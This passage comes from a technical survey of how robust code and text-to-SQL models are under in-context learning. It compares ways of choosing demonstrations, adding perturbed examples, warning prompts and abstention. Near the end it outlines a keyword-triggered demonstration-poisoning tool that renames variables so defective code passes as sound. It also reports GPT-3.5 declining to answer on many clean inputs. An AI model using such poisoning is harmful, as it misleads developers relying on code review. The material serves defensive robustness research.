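| Question | Distance from the centre of its group |
|---|---|
| what is the capital of texas | 1.61 |
| what is the capital of ohio | 2.00 |
| what is the capital of iowa | 2.00 |
| which rivers cross texas | 1.61 |
| which rivers cross utah | 2.00 |
| which rivers cross maine | 2.00 |

A word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the question, multiplied by the logarithm (to base 2 here) of the pool size divided by the number of questions that contain the word. "Capital" is in three of the six questions, so its weight is log₂(6/3), or 1. "Texas" is in two and gets 1.58, and "ohio" is in one and gets 2.58. Each question becomes a list of weights, one for every word in the pool, with zeros for the words it lacks.

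K-means starts from two provisional centres and assigns each question to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its questions and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The best division of this pool puts the capitals in one group and the rivers in the other. The rule then picks the Texas question from each group, which is closest to the average because "texas" is the least unusual of the state names. The prompt therefore shows one question of each kind, whereas two questions drawn at random would be of the same kind 40% of the time.

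The edit-distance version needs some modification, because strings have no average. Presumably an actual question served as the centre of each group.

All seven rules use only the questions, not the correct queries, so a team with a log of unlabelled user questions could choose 50 first and pay an expert to write queries for just those.

### How much did clustering help?

The scores below are in percent. The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words in the chosen questions divided by the total number of words, so repetitive questions have a low TTR.

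| Rule | GeoQuery standard | GeoQuery perturbation | GeoQuery robust | GeoQuery TTR | Scholar robust | Scholar TTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, TF-IDF | 85.64 | 77.74 | 85.10 | 10.26 | 62.61 | 33.11 |
| Clustering, edit distance | 81.32 | 74.41 | 82.40 | 8.47 | 60.68 | 31.40 |
| Low confidence | 74.73 | 69.80 | 78.77 | 7.68 | 55.31 | 28.18 |
| Clustering, Sentence-BERT | 78.41 | 68.93 | 78.02 | 7.24 | 60.24 | 29.91 |
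| Random | 74.18 | 66.58 | 73.22 | 6.44 | 55.97 | 25.67 |
| High perplexity | 73.14 | 62.11 | 70.36 | 5.94 | 53.97 | 21.15 |
| Low perplexity | 70.76 | 45.71 | 50.82 | 3.22 | 47.18 | 14.17 |

Choosing demonstrations by TF-IDF clustering gave a robust accuracy of 85.10% on GeoQuery, compared with 73.22% for random choice and 50.82% for the low-perplexity rule. A 12-point gain over random choice just from changing the demonstrations would be remarkable for a method that takes so little compute.

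But the random baseline is suspect. Zhuo and colleagues had earlier tested 50 random demonstrations on GeoQuery and got a standard accuracy of 84.62% and a robust accuracy of 83.22%. In this comparison, the same setting scores about ten points lower on both. They attribute the difference to a separate run with other random demonstrations, but such a run would be very unlikely to reproduce any of the earlier numbers exactly. The perturbation accuracy on GeoQuery is 66.58% both times, and the perturbation and robust accuracies on Scholar also match the earlier run to two decimal places.

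Against the earlier run, TF-IDF clustering improves robust accuracy by 1.9 points instead of 11.9, and standard accuracy by 1.0 instead of 11.5. It isn't clear which baseline is right. The earlier run's figures are arithmetically impossible. The later baseline's are possible only if Codex, after perturbation, correctly answered nearly half of the questions it had got wrong in their original form, which would be odd.

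Two comparisons hold whichever run is used. TF-IDF clustering beats random choice by 11 points in perturbation accuracy on GeoQuery and by 6.6 points in robust accuracy on Scholar, although the GeoQuery result relies on a number that somebody may have copied from one table to the other. Clustering probably helped, but these data can't show by how much. Zhuo and colleagues give a single score for each rule and don't report how much scores vary between random sets.

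The evidence that a bad choice does harm is stronger. Fifty low-perplexity demonstrations gave a perturbation accuracy of 45.71%, lower than the 53.38% that Codex reached with five random ones. Standard accuracy hardly suffered, so a developer who tested only clean questions might not have noticed anything wrong. (The low-perplexity result on Scholar fails the arithmetic check, so it is better to rely on GeoQuery here.)

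### Lexical diversity as the explanation

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that varied vocabulary in the demonstrations makes Codex more robust. On GeoQuery, the seven rules rank in the same order by TTR as by robust accuracy. On Scholar, the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Two other diversity measures, Yule's I and MTLD, give broadly similar rankings.

The match is striking, but it depends partly on the doubtful baseline. If random choice scores 83.22% on GeoQuery, it ranks second in robustness but fifth in diversity. Seven rules on two datasets can also show only a correlation. Questions with more varied words probably also cover more varied topics and need more varied queries, and any of these differences could improve robustness. Separating these causes would take an experiment that rewords the demonstrations while keeping their queries the same, or varies the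 queries while keeping the vocabulary narrow.

Research on longer prompts makes a large benefit from clustering less likely. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested the same method, taking the example nearest each cluster centre, with 64 demonstrations on three models and 18 datasets. The method beat random choice by a statistically significant margin in only 7 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, six of them in classification. The proposed explanation is that, in almost all the datasets, 64 examples already spanned over 80% of the region that the full dataset occupies when each example is turned into a vector. Choosing carefully should help more with only ten demonstrations, as on Scholar. None of the 18 datasets involved code or altered inputs, so the GeoQuery result could still be real.

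### When more demonstrations stop helping

Codex was still improving at 50 demonstrations, but newer models often level off much earlier. In *BiomedSQL* (2025), a benchmark of database questions from biomedical research, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 54.0% with one demonstration to 61.3% with ten, and was 61.0% with forty. In *Bridging the Gap* (2025), the accuracy of GLM-4 on two text-to-SQL benchmarks peaked at three demonstrations and then declined. *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) reports that GPT-4o improved with each of the first three demonstrations, but only from 51.85% to 53.84% in total. These results are all for ordinary questions, so a defender can use them to judge where extra demonstrations stop improving general accuracy, which was also the main benefit for Codex.

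Results for program code are less encouraging. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) had three Gemini models translate programs between six languages, with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 randomly chosen demonstrations. With 25 demonstrations, 61.8% of translations compiled for both Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 53.8% and 57.4% respectively with none. With 625, the share fell, for some models almost to its level with no demonstrations, while the estimated cost of a translation by Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 8 cents to $1.68.

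The paper calls this compilation rate "Pass@1", but a program that compiles may still be wrong. Of the translations from C# to C++, 97% compiled but only about 22% were fully correct. With the longest prompts, the share of fully correct translations also fell from its peak, so the conclusion doesn't rest on compilation alone.

Even a few demonstrations can be unhelpful. *UniPar* (2025) tried up to three for translating parallel programs, which split their work among many processors. One or two made almost no difference to how often the translated programs compiled, and three noticeably lowered the rate. Llama 3.3 70B made small syntax errors even on programs similar or identical to the one in its prompt. *CL4SE* (2026) concludes that when models write programs from descriptions, bare input-output examples give strong models little guidance and may act as noise. Adding an explanation to each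 example improved pass@1 for all the models tested, by 3% to 5.7% for weaker and code-specialised ones.

HumanEval problems often include a sample call and its result. *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added up to ten more per problem. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's score fell from 68.0% to 62.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 57.6% to 50.4%. This is weak evidence about few-shot prompting, because the added calls give more facts about the problem itself rather than showing solved problems of the same type. The drop may also exaggerate the harm. The added calls came from the unit tests, so problems with many tests contributed more versions to the average, and those problems may be harder.

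The readability of the demonstrations can matter more than their number. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) found that removing descriptive variable names from the code examples in the prompt lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points, while changes to formatting mattered much less. Variable names are therefore the first thing to check when taking demonstrations from a real codebase.

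### Choosing demonstrations for each question

A system can search the pool for demonstrations that suit each question instead of using a fixed set. Long, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval*, using GeoQuery and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, OpenAI's recommended replacement for Codex. The answers were expressions in a small formal language rather than SQL, and had to match the reference exactly.

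Accuracy was 11.4% with four random demonstrations. It rose to 72.1% with four found by BM25, a standard keyword search, and to 78.2% with four found by a specially trained search model. The gap is probably larger than it would be for SQL, because the model can already write SQL but has to learn this language from the prompt.

The trained search model learns to avoid redundant choices. For each training question, Long and colleagues break the correct expression into small pieces of structure, pick the demonstration that contains the most of these pieces, and then pick the one that contains the most of the remaining pieces. The search model learns to imitate these choices from the question's wording alone, since it won't have the correct expression for a new question. On COVR-10, an artificial dataset whose test expressions contain unfamiliar structures, keyword search scored 1.7% and random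 choice scored 24.6%. Four near-copies of one demonstration can evidently be worse than four unrelated ones. This fits the idea that diversity helps, but suggests that the answers should vary in structure rather than the questions in wording.

Text-to-SQL studies also support choosing examples by structure. *Bridging the Gap* found that the demonstration with the most similar question often had a very different SQL query, and it searches by an abstract pattern of the query instead. *DCG-SQL* (2025) searches by the question and schema together. Using its demonstrations in DAIL-SQL, an existing system, raised accuracy from 71.2% to 75.6% in one setting and from 54.8% to 61.3% in another.

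In *Is Long Context All You Need?*, Chung, Kakkar and colleagues (2025) found that adding many demonstrations with similar questions did not necessarily improve Gemini 1.5 Pro much. Synthetic demonstrations that used the target database and typical SQL constructions worked better, but they helped on easy questions but not on challenging ones, and they lowered accuracy on a complicated corporate database.

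Searching for each question also makes long prompts more expensive, because a provider can process a fixed set of demonstrations once and reuse the result, but must process a changing set every time. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise, such as keeping 80 of 100 demonstrations fixed and choosing the other 20 for their similarity to the question. On reasoning, classification and tool-use tasks, this matched or beat the best alternative at as little as a tenth of the cost. The benefit of searching also shrinks as the prompt grows. On a dataset of banking queries, *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found that keyword search beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration but only 4.9 points with 1,500.

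When the system searches for demonstrations instead of using a fixed set, altering the question can change which ones it finds, so the model may get less useful demonstrations when it most needs good ones. Keyword search looks especially vulnerable because a paraphrase replaces the words it relies on. Searching by query structure may also be vulnerable, since the system has to guess the structure from the question.

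Recent models are not consistent about that structure. *SQLStructEval* (2026) paraphrased 200 questions. For 90% of them, at least one paraphrase changed the query structure that GPT-5-mini most often produced. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 36.5%. A query with a different structure can still be correct, so these are not error rates. But Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, found models far more brittle under paraphrase than standard benchmarks suggest, and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were the most brittle.

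A developer can test for this weakness before querying the code model by running the search on the original and altered versions of each question and counting how many demonstrations the two searches have in common.

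## Adding perturbed examples to the prompt

Ordinary demonstrations made Codex much better at GeoQuery but only slightly more robust. An obvious next step is to put altered inputs in the prompt together with their correct answers. This borrows the main idea of adversarial training but leaves the weights alone. The developer perturbs the questions in some demonstrations, keeps the correct answers, and adds the new pairs to the ordinary ones. In an SQL prompt, it could look like this (both questions are invented):

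```sql
-- what is the capital of ohio
SELECT capital FROM state WHERE state_name = 'ohio';

-- which city is ohio's seat of government
SELECT capital FROM state WHERE state_name = 'ohio';
```

If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the perturbed version of question $x_i$, the model now predicts

$$y' = \underset{y \in \mathcal{Y}}{\arg\max}\; P(y \mid x, \mathcal{M} \cup \mathcal{M}_{\text{adv}}, \mathcal{T};\, \theta), \qquad \mathcal{M}_{\text{adv}} = \{(\tilde{x}_i, y_i)\}$$

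The perturbed copies need no new labels, because rewording a question doesn't change its answer. A script or paraphrasing tool can produce them, whereas an expert has to write a query for each new ordinary example. But a perturbed copy takes up as much of the prompt as a new ordinary example, so a fair test has to give both the same amount of prompt space.

### A tiny gain for Codex

Zhuo and colleagues made this comparison. They started with ten ordinary demonstrations for GeoQuery and five for Scholar, then doubled the number by adding perturbed ones, using one kind of alteration at a time. As a control, they doubled the number with ordinary examples instead. They tested every prompt on all seven kinds of altered question and averaged the robust accuracies. Here is a selection of the results, in percent:

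| Demonstrations | GeoQuery standard | GeoQuery robust | Scholar standard | Scholar robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 74.37 | 77.28 | 23.08 | 53.10 |
| Plus typos | 73.62 | 77.32 | 34.99 | 52.75 |
| Plus synonyms | 74.47 | 78.05 | 34.86 | 53.12 |
| Plus meaningless endings | 75.08 | 78.31 | 35.71 | 55.08 |
| Plus paraphrases | 75.51 | 78.47 | 35.85 | 56.58 |
| Plus as many ordinary ones | 79.67 | 78.74 | 40.32 | 55.97 |

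Paraphrases worked best, but they raised robust accuracy on GeoQuery by only 1.19 points. Codex had answered about 135 of the 182 original questions correctly, so the gain equals about 1.6 questions. The ordinary examples beat the paraphrases by 0.27 points, or less than half a question. Neither difference is large enough to mean much. On Scholar, the paraphrases beat the ordinary examples by 0.61 points, again less than one question.

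The control did much better on standard accuracy. On GeoQuery, new ordinary examples raised it by 5.3 points, or about ten questions, and paraphrases raised it by 1.1 points, or about two. This affects how to read the robust accuracies, because each covers only the questions Codex answered correctly before perturbation, and that number differs. Multiplying standard accuracy by robust accuracy gives the share of all questions that Codex got right both before and after perturbation. On Scholar that share is 20.3% with paraphrases and 22.6% with new ordinary examples, so the control did better there too.

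Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the new ordinary examples helped more because their language was more varied. The queries may also matter, since a new example adds a new query to the prompt, while a paraphrased copy only rewords a question whose query is already there.

A developer with spare labelled examples should add those before adding paraphrased copies of existing ones. If a developer has only ten examples and can't get more, paraphrased copies might help slightly, but they make the prompt longer.

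Even these small differences are doubtful, because the robust accuracies reported for 10 and 20 ordinary GeoQuery demonstrations are among those that failed the earlier arithmetic check. Zhuo and colleagues give no perturbation accuracies for the prompts with perturbed examples, so readers cannot check those results the same way.

Scholar's scores with five and ten demonstrations may come from different sets of questions. Nearly all the scores with five correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 182, the size of the GeoQuery test set, while the scores with ten correspond to whole numbers out of 315. For example, 23.08% is 42 out of 182, and 40.32% is 127 out of 315. This mismatch could account for part of the rise in Scholar's standard accuracy from 23% to over 33%, which Zhuo and colleagues call a significant improvement. It also casts doubt on the steep improvement from five to ten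 ordinary demonstrations.

### A large gain for function naming

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with the same basic method. They added function bodies that the attack had altered, each with its correct name, to their usual demonstrations. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of functions.

| Model | ASR without (%) | ASR with (%) | Altered functions misnamed |
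|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21.04 | 14.63 | 141 → 98 of 670 |
| Claude 2 | 22.99 | 10.91 | 137 → 65 of 596 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 25.11 | 9.70 | 119 → 46 of 474 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.49 | 30.15 | 179 → 183 of 607 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 53.33 | 66.67 | 48 → 60 of 90 |

The attack success rate fell by more than half for both Claude models and by almost a third for GPT-4. These drops, of 43 to 73 functions, are probably too large to be due to chance. With the defense, Claude 2 misnamed fewer of the altered functions (65) than of the same functions in their original form (80). It had named all of the original functions correctly before the prompt changed.

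The defense had no effect on GPT-3.5. CodeLlama did worse with the defense according to Zhang and colleagues' table, although they write that its ASR fell. As in the undefended test, the CodeLlama result is weak evidence.

### Why the results differ

Codex had about as much room to improve as GPT-4. Its robust accuracy of 77.28% on GeoQuery is equivalent to an ASR of 22.7%, close to GPT-4's starting ASR. Paraphrased examples lowered Codex's ASR to 21.5%, while the defense for function naming lowered GPT-4's to 14.6%.

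A likelier explanation is how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test inputs. The attack on function names adds recognisable code, such as print statements with no purpose and branches that never run. A few demonstrations may be enough to teach the model that such lines are irrelevant to the function's name. Paraphrases of different questions have much less in common, so the model can learn little from one about the next. Zhuo and colleagues also averaged over seven kinds of alteration, only one of which matched the examples in the prompt. If typos in the prompt helped against typos in the question, the benefit would barely show in the average. A defender who guesses the attack wrongly should probably expect a gain closer to the one for Codex.

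The tasks differ too. The model names a function by picking from 500 candidates, and it may succeed just by ignoring the inserted lines. For a paraphrased question, it has to work out the meaning from the new wording and then write a complete query.

The choice of model clearly matters, since the same defense helped both Claude models and did nothing for GPT-3.5, but the pattern is unclear. Codex's small gain might be because it was the oldest of these models, but GPT-3.5 was newer and gained nothing.

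Finally, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether adding ordinary examples would work as well. They compared a prompt with perturbed functions to a shorter prompt without them, so some of the improvement may have come from having more solved examples of any kind. On GeoQuery, ordinary examples did at least as well as perturbed ones. The same might be true of function naming, though it would be surprising if a few more ordinary functions cut Claude Instant 1's ASR from 25% to 10%.

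A developer can settle the question for a particular system by comparing three prompts of equal length. The first contains only ordinary examples, the second contains half as many, each with a perturbed copy, and the third contains the same examples as the first, with some perturbed in place. Neither study tried the third prompt, which adds perturbations without reducing the number of distinct examples.

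### Controlled tests on language tasks

Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, perturbed examples in place, though for reasoning problems in ordinary language. Every prompt contained eight solved problems, of which they perturbed none, one, two, four or all eight. They perturbed the final question in the same way. Because the number of examples stayed the same, it can't explain any improvement.

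On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy on perturbed questions rose by an average of 3.5 points when all eight examples were perturbed instead of none. The gains ranged from 1.1 to 11.4 points. That average covers three kinds of perturbation: replacing words with synonyms, repeating a sentence, and giving away an intermediate result. It excludes typos, because perturbed examples did not help against them. Zheng and Saparov suspect that the model had already seen plenty of typos in its training data. Examples with typos were also the least useful addition to Codex's prompts.

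The gain for GPT-3.5 shows that it can learn from perturbed examples on at least some tasks, even though the same family of models gained nothing from them in function naming.

In *RoCoIns*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied function names, tested perturbed examples on sentiment analysis and on judging how two sentences relate. They were motivated by Dai and colleagues' theory that demonstrations act as implicit fine-tuning. If so, perturbed demonstrations should act as implicit adversarial training.

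Their headline result is a 5.66-point reduction in ASR for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but most of it has nothing to do with perturbed examples. They also rewrote the instructions in the form of a Python class, which they found less ambiguous than plain English. The average ASRs over eight test sets separate the two changes:

| Prompt | text-davinci-003 (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, plain English | 36.84 | 34.68 |
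| Ordinary demonstrations, plain English | 20.02 | 20.93 |
| Ordinary demonstrations, code-style instructions | 17.58 | 17.29 |
| Ordinary and perturbed demonstrations, code-style instructions | 16.47 | 15.27 |

The last two rows use the same number of demonstrations, so perturbed examples account for 1.1 points with text-davinci-003 and 2.0 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo. More than half of the GPT-3.5 Turbo gain comes from one test set, in which the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Without that test set, the average gain is 1.0 point. The perturbed examples slightly worsened results on two of the eight test sets.

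Adding four to six ordinary demonstrations to a prompt that had none made a much bigger difference of 14 to 17 points, though this comparison is less exact because some of the scores without demonstrations come from an earlier study by other researchers. As with Codex, ordinary demonstrations should therefore take priority over perturbed ones.

None of this transfers directly to code. Some of the altered restaurant reviews in *RoCoIns* also reverse the original opinion. Unlike paraphrasing or renaming a variable, this changes the correct answer, so it is a different kind of test.

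### Can demonstrations make a model robust in theory?

Kumano (2026) proves in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that ordinary demonstrations are not enough to make linear transformers robust. These models are simplified relatives of the networks behind language models. Each task is to sort points into two classes. The model gets *N* unperturbed, labeled points and must label a new point, which an attacker may move by a limited distance. The data are Gaussian, meaning each feature varies around its average in a bell curve. The tasks differ in the directions along which the features lie, so the model must infer those directions from the demonstrations.

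A small invented example shows where standard training goes wrong. Suppose each point has two features that indicate its class. Feature A is strong but noisy, with an average of 1 and a variance of 1. Feature B is weak but steady, with an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The best rule adds up the features with weights *w*, where

$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

Here μ contains the averages and Σ the variances. The number τ is zero when there is no attacker and increases with the distance the attacker can move a point. For uncorrelated features, as here, each weight is simply the average divided by the variance plus τ. Without an attacker, the weights for A and B are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the rule relies heavily on the steady feature. If the attacker can move points by about 0.51, τ is 1, and the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1. The formula gives these accuracies:

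| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean points | 1 | 10 | 92% | 1% |
| Best under attack | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85% | 69% |

The attacker wrecks the clean rule because a shift of 0.5 is five times the average of the feature it relies on.

Kumano proves that a linear transformer with standard training learns the clean rule whenever the features differ in variance as they do here, even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited clean demonstrations. The model can infer the current task from the demonstrations, but its training has already determined how it weighs strong features against steady ones. If the training included attacks on many different tasks and the model has enough layers, it approaches the best possible accuracy under attack on new tasks, using only clean demonstrations. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers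 may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, an earlier analysis of single-layer models, had broadly similar results.

Robustness also requires more demonstrations. To come within a fixed distance of the best possible accuracy, the model needs only one demonstration when inputs are clean, but the number it needs under attack grows with the square root of the number of features.

Kumano also trained more realistic six-layer transformers to classify images. On the Caltech-256 dataset, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.0% to 74.6%.

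The proof fits the Codex results, in which more ordinary demonstrations improved general accuracy far more than robustness. But the theory covers Gaussian points rather than database questions, and it leaves out perturbed demonstrations. In the example above, such demonstrations might show that feature B is unreliable and shift the weights towards A. Whether a model with standard training would make that adjustment is an open question in Kumano's setting. Most users of code models also cannot apply the theory's remedy. Those with access to the weights could instead fine-tune on perturbed examples, as *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) does with changes to characters, words and sentences.

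### Tampered and faulty demonstrations

Demonstrations can also be a way to attack a model. Ge, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence*, imagine an attacker who publishes a tool that supplies good demonstrations for a task such as finding defects in code. The tool works as advertised until a keyword chosen by the attacker appears in the code. It then does the following:

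1. It finds demonstrations that closely resemble the user's code.
2. It picks out their local variables and asks a language model for plausible replacement names.
3. It tries out renamings on the target model until a small set of changes flips the answer, so that defective code passes as sound.

Ge and colleagues report that the attack had success rates of up to 50.02% on classification tasks and reduced average scores on generation tasks by up to 61.72%. It worked on both open and commercial models, and existing filters had limited success in stopping it.

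This attack does almost the same thing as the defense, except that the attacker searches for the variable names that do the most damage. Renaming a local variable leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so a tampered demonstration can still be correct. Renaming can also hurt without an attacker, since code examples tend to work less well without descriptive names. Inserting dead code or print statements into demonstrations therefore looks safer than renaming variables, and these insertions were part of what worked for Claude and GPT-4.

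Research on simplified models also shows that in-context learning can be fragile. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), an attacker can hijack a single-layer linear transformer by altering just one token of its context. Adversarial training made larger, GPT-2-style models more resistant, even when the attacker altered more examples than in training. Attacks transferred easily between small transformers but poorly between larger ones, even ones that differed only in their random initialization. However, Ge and colleagues designed their tampered demonstrations to transfer to commercial models and report that they can.

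A developer can also introduce faulty demonstrations by accident. Zheng and Saparov point out that repeating a sentence such as "A man walked into the bar" could change the correct answer to a counting problem. Similarly, a paraphrasing tool can change the meaning of a database question, which makes the demonstration wrong if the developer keeps the old query. Running the original and altered programs on the same inputs will catch most such errors in code. Somebody has to read the paraphrased questions, but this takes only a few minutes for ten or twenty demonstrations.

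## Instructing the model to ignore misleading content or to abstain

Writing a sentence or two of instructions is easier than creating perturbed examples for a prompt. A developer can warn the model that the input may be misleading, allow it to decline to answer, or ask it to work through the problem before answering.

### A warning before and after the problem

Hossen and Hei call their warning "guided prompting". Before the problem, they tell the model that the text may contain misleading code or statements, and that it should "focus solely on the primary problem defined in the docstring". After the problem, they remind it to write a clear and accurate solution and disregard anything misleading. The prompt contains no demonstrations.

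They tested the warning against the lines that GPT-4 Turbo had added to HumanEval and MBPP problems. The table shows how many pass@1 points each model lost to the attack, how many it regained with the warning, and the share of the loss regained (the ANR). The points were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | HumanEval lost | Regained | ANR (%) | MBPP lost | Regained | ANR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
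| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.6 | 17.6 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 11.2 | 77.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7 | 9.4 | 47.7 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.6 | 64.0 | 12.1 | 6.6 | 54.5 |
| Phind 34B | 12.7 | 13.0 | 102.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 50.4 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 13.4 | 6.9 | 51.5 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 9.6 | 7.6 | 79.2 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 11.4 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 25.0 |
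| WizardCoder 15B | 19.0 | 3.2 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| OctoCoder 15B | 12.2 | 2.6 | 21.3 | 12.3 | 2.0 | 16.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 8.3 | 4.6 | 55.4 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 6.4 | 2.2 | 34.4 | 15.8 | −0.6 | −3.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 10.2 | 5.3 | 52.0 | 12.9 | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Across all twelve models, the warning recovered 56% of the lost points on HumanEval and 33% on MBPP, a good result for a few added sentences. The two negative values amount to two or three problems out of 427, so the warning didn't help those models but probably didn't harm them.

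Eight of the nine open models recovered a larger share on HumanEval than on MBPP. The wording of the warning may be one reason. The warning directs the model to the docstring, which in a HumanEval problem contains the real task and comes before the misleading lines. MBPP problems are plain descriptions with no docstring.

Hossen and Hei suggest that larger models gain more because they are better at following the instruction and filtering out distractions. But size alone doesn't explain the results, since CodeLlama 34B recovered a smaller share than CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval and nothing on MBPP. Phind 34B, a CodeLlama 34B that the company Phind trained further, regained 13.0 points on HumanEval, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model regained 2.2.

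The extra training may have made Phind better at following instructions, but it also made it a much better programmer, with a clean HumanEval score of 73.4% against 49.1%. Programming skill fits the recovery results equally well. On MBPP, the models with clean scores above 70% each recovered at least a quarter of their loss, while the others each recovered less than a fifth. Hossen and Hei did not measure instruction following separately, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

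Phind's ANR of 102.4% means it scored 73.7% with the attack and the warning, about half a problem above its clean score. That doesn't show that the warning cancelled the attack completely, because the results don't include a test of the warning on clean problems. If the warning raised Phind's clean score to 77%, for example, the misleading lines would still be lowering its score by 3.3 points.

Because of the same gap, a drawback of the warning could go unnoticed. A clean problem may include a helper function that the solution needs, and a model warned about misleading code might ignore it. The warning would also work against users who wanted the added lines kept.

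Lam and colleagues tried a similar instruction on output prediction, telling three models, "Please ignore the comments and any other non-code elements in the code snippet." When the models answered directly, the instruction made almost no difference. Misleading comments had cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 67.8% to 39.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B each gained about one or two tenths of a percentage point.

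These models could get many of the programs right when there were no comments, but couldn't ignore the comments when told to. The difference from guided prompting might be due to the task. A model that writes a program can leave the stray lines out of its solution, but a model that must give a return value immediately has no intermediate step in which to disregard a comment.

### Letting the model say "I don't know"

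A model that has to pick one of 500 function names will pick one even when it has little basis for the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a line to the final message that allowed the model to answer "I don't know". They hoped it would give this answer for perturbed functions instead of misnaming them.

GPT-3.5 seemed to do that. It declined on 83.2% of the attacked functions, and its attack success rate fell from 29.5% to 6.4%. But it also declined on 27.8% of clean functions, and its clean accuracy dropped from 60.7% to 40.6%. GPT-4 never declined.

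The ASR doesn't show how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining, so the next table converts the percentages into counts of attacked functions.

| Model | Without the option: right / wrong | With it: right / wrong / declined | Accuracy when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 428 / 179 | 63 / 39 / 505 | 70.5 → 61.8 |
| Claude 2 | 459 / 137 | 434 / 114 / 48 | 77.0 → 79.2 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 355 / 119 | 344 / 100 / 30 | 74.9 → 77.5 |
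| GPT-4 | 529 / 141 | 522 / 148 / 0 | 79.0 → 77.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42 / 48 | 7 / 1 / 82 | 46.7 → 87.5 |

By declining to answer, GPT-3.5 avoided 140 wrong answers but lost 365 right ones. When it did answer, it was right less often than before. Declining at random would have kept its accuracy at about 70%, so GPT-3.5 was not singling out the functions it was likely to get wrong. Accuracy on the clean functions it answered also fell, from 60.7% to 56.2%.

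The Claude models declined to answer more sensibly, but they rarely declined. Claude 2 avoided 23 wrong answers and lost 25 right ones. That trade could be worthwhile where a wrong name does more damage than a missing one, but the effect is small. CodeLlama answered only eight of its 90 functions, too few to judge.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a high rate of declining could help detect attacks on GPT-3.5. This would work only if attacks were common. If one input in a hundred were adversarial and the two rates held, GPT-3.5 would decline to answer about 28 of every hundred inputs, and 97% of those would be harmless.

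Adding the option to abstain also made perturbed demonstrations less effective. The demonstrations alone had cut Claude 2's ASR to 10.9%, but with the option added it was 18.1%, even though the model almost never abstained. The ASRs of GPT-4 and Claude Instant 1 rose slightly too. It isn't clear why. A developer could try including an example of abstaining, since every demonstration in these prompts ended with a name.

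### Asking how confident the model is

A confidence score would be more flexible than a yes-or-no option, because the developer could choose the threshold. The score has to be well calibrated, so that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Earlier research had found that language models' confidence was well calibrated on some tasks, so Zhang and colleagues asked for a probability between 0 and 1 after each function name.

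To check the scores, they sent the same prompt repeatedly at a very low temperature. They expected the model to repeat its high-confidence answers and vary its low-confidence ones. Instead, it gave one function the same name every time while its stated confidence varied. For another function, the name kept changing while the confidence stayed high, so they gave up on the idea.

This was a reasonable decision for 2023, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. The paper describes two functions and reports no calibration figures. It also compares confidence with consistency rather than correctness, and an adversarial input could make a model consistently wrong.

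Where the provider exposes them, a developer can also look at the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, used two measures of uncertainty at each step *t*:

$$H_t = -\sum_{i} p_t(i)\log_2 p_t(i), \qquad \Delta_t = p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$$

The first measure is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The second is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. If a model gives two tokens 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit and the gap is 0. If it gives one 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the gap is 0.8.

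Liu and colleagues tested whether uncertainty early in an answer predicts that the finished program will fail. They report an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure shows more uncertainty than a randomly chosen success, and random guessing would score 0.5. A filter built on this signal would miss many failures and block many programs that would have worked. Uncertainty over the whole answer might predict failure better, but it can only be measured after the model has written the program.

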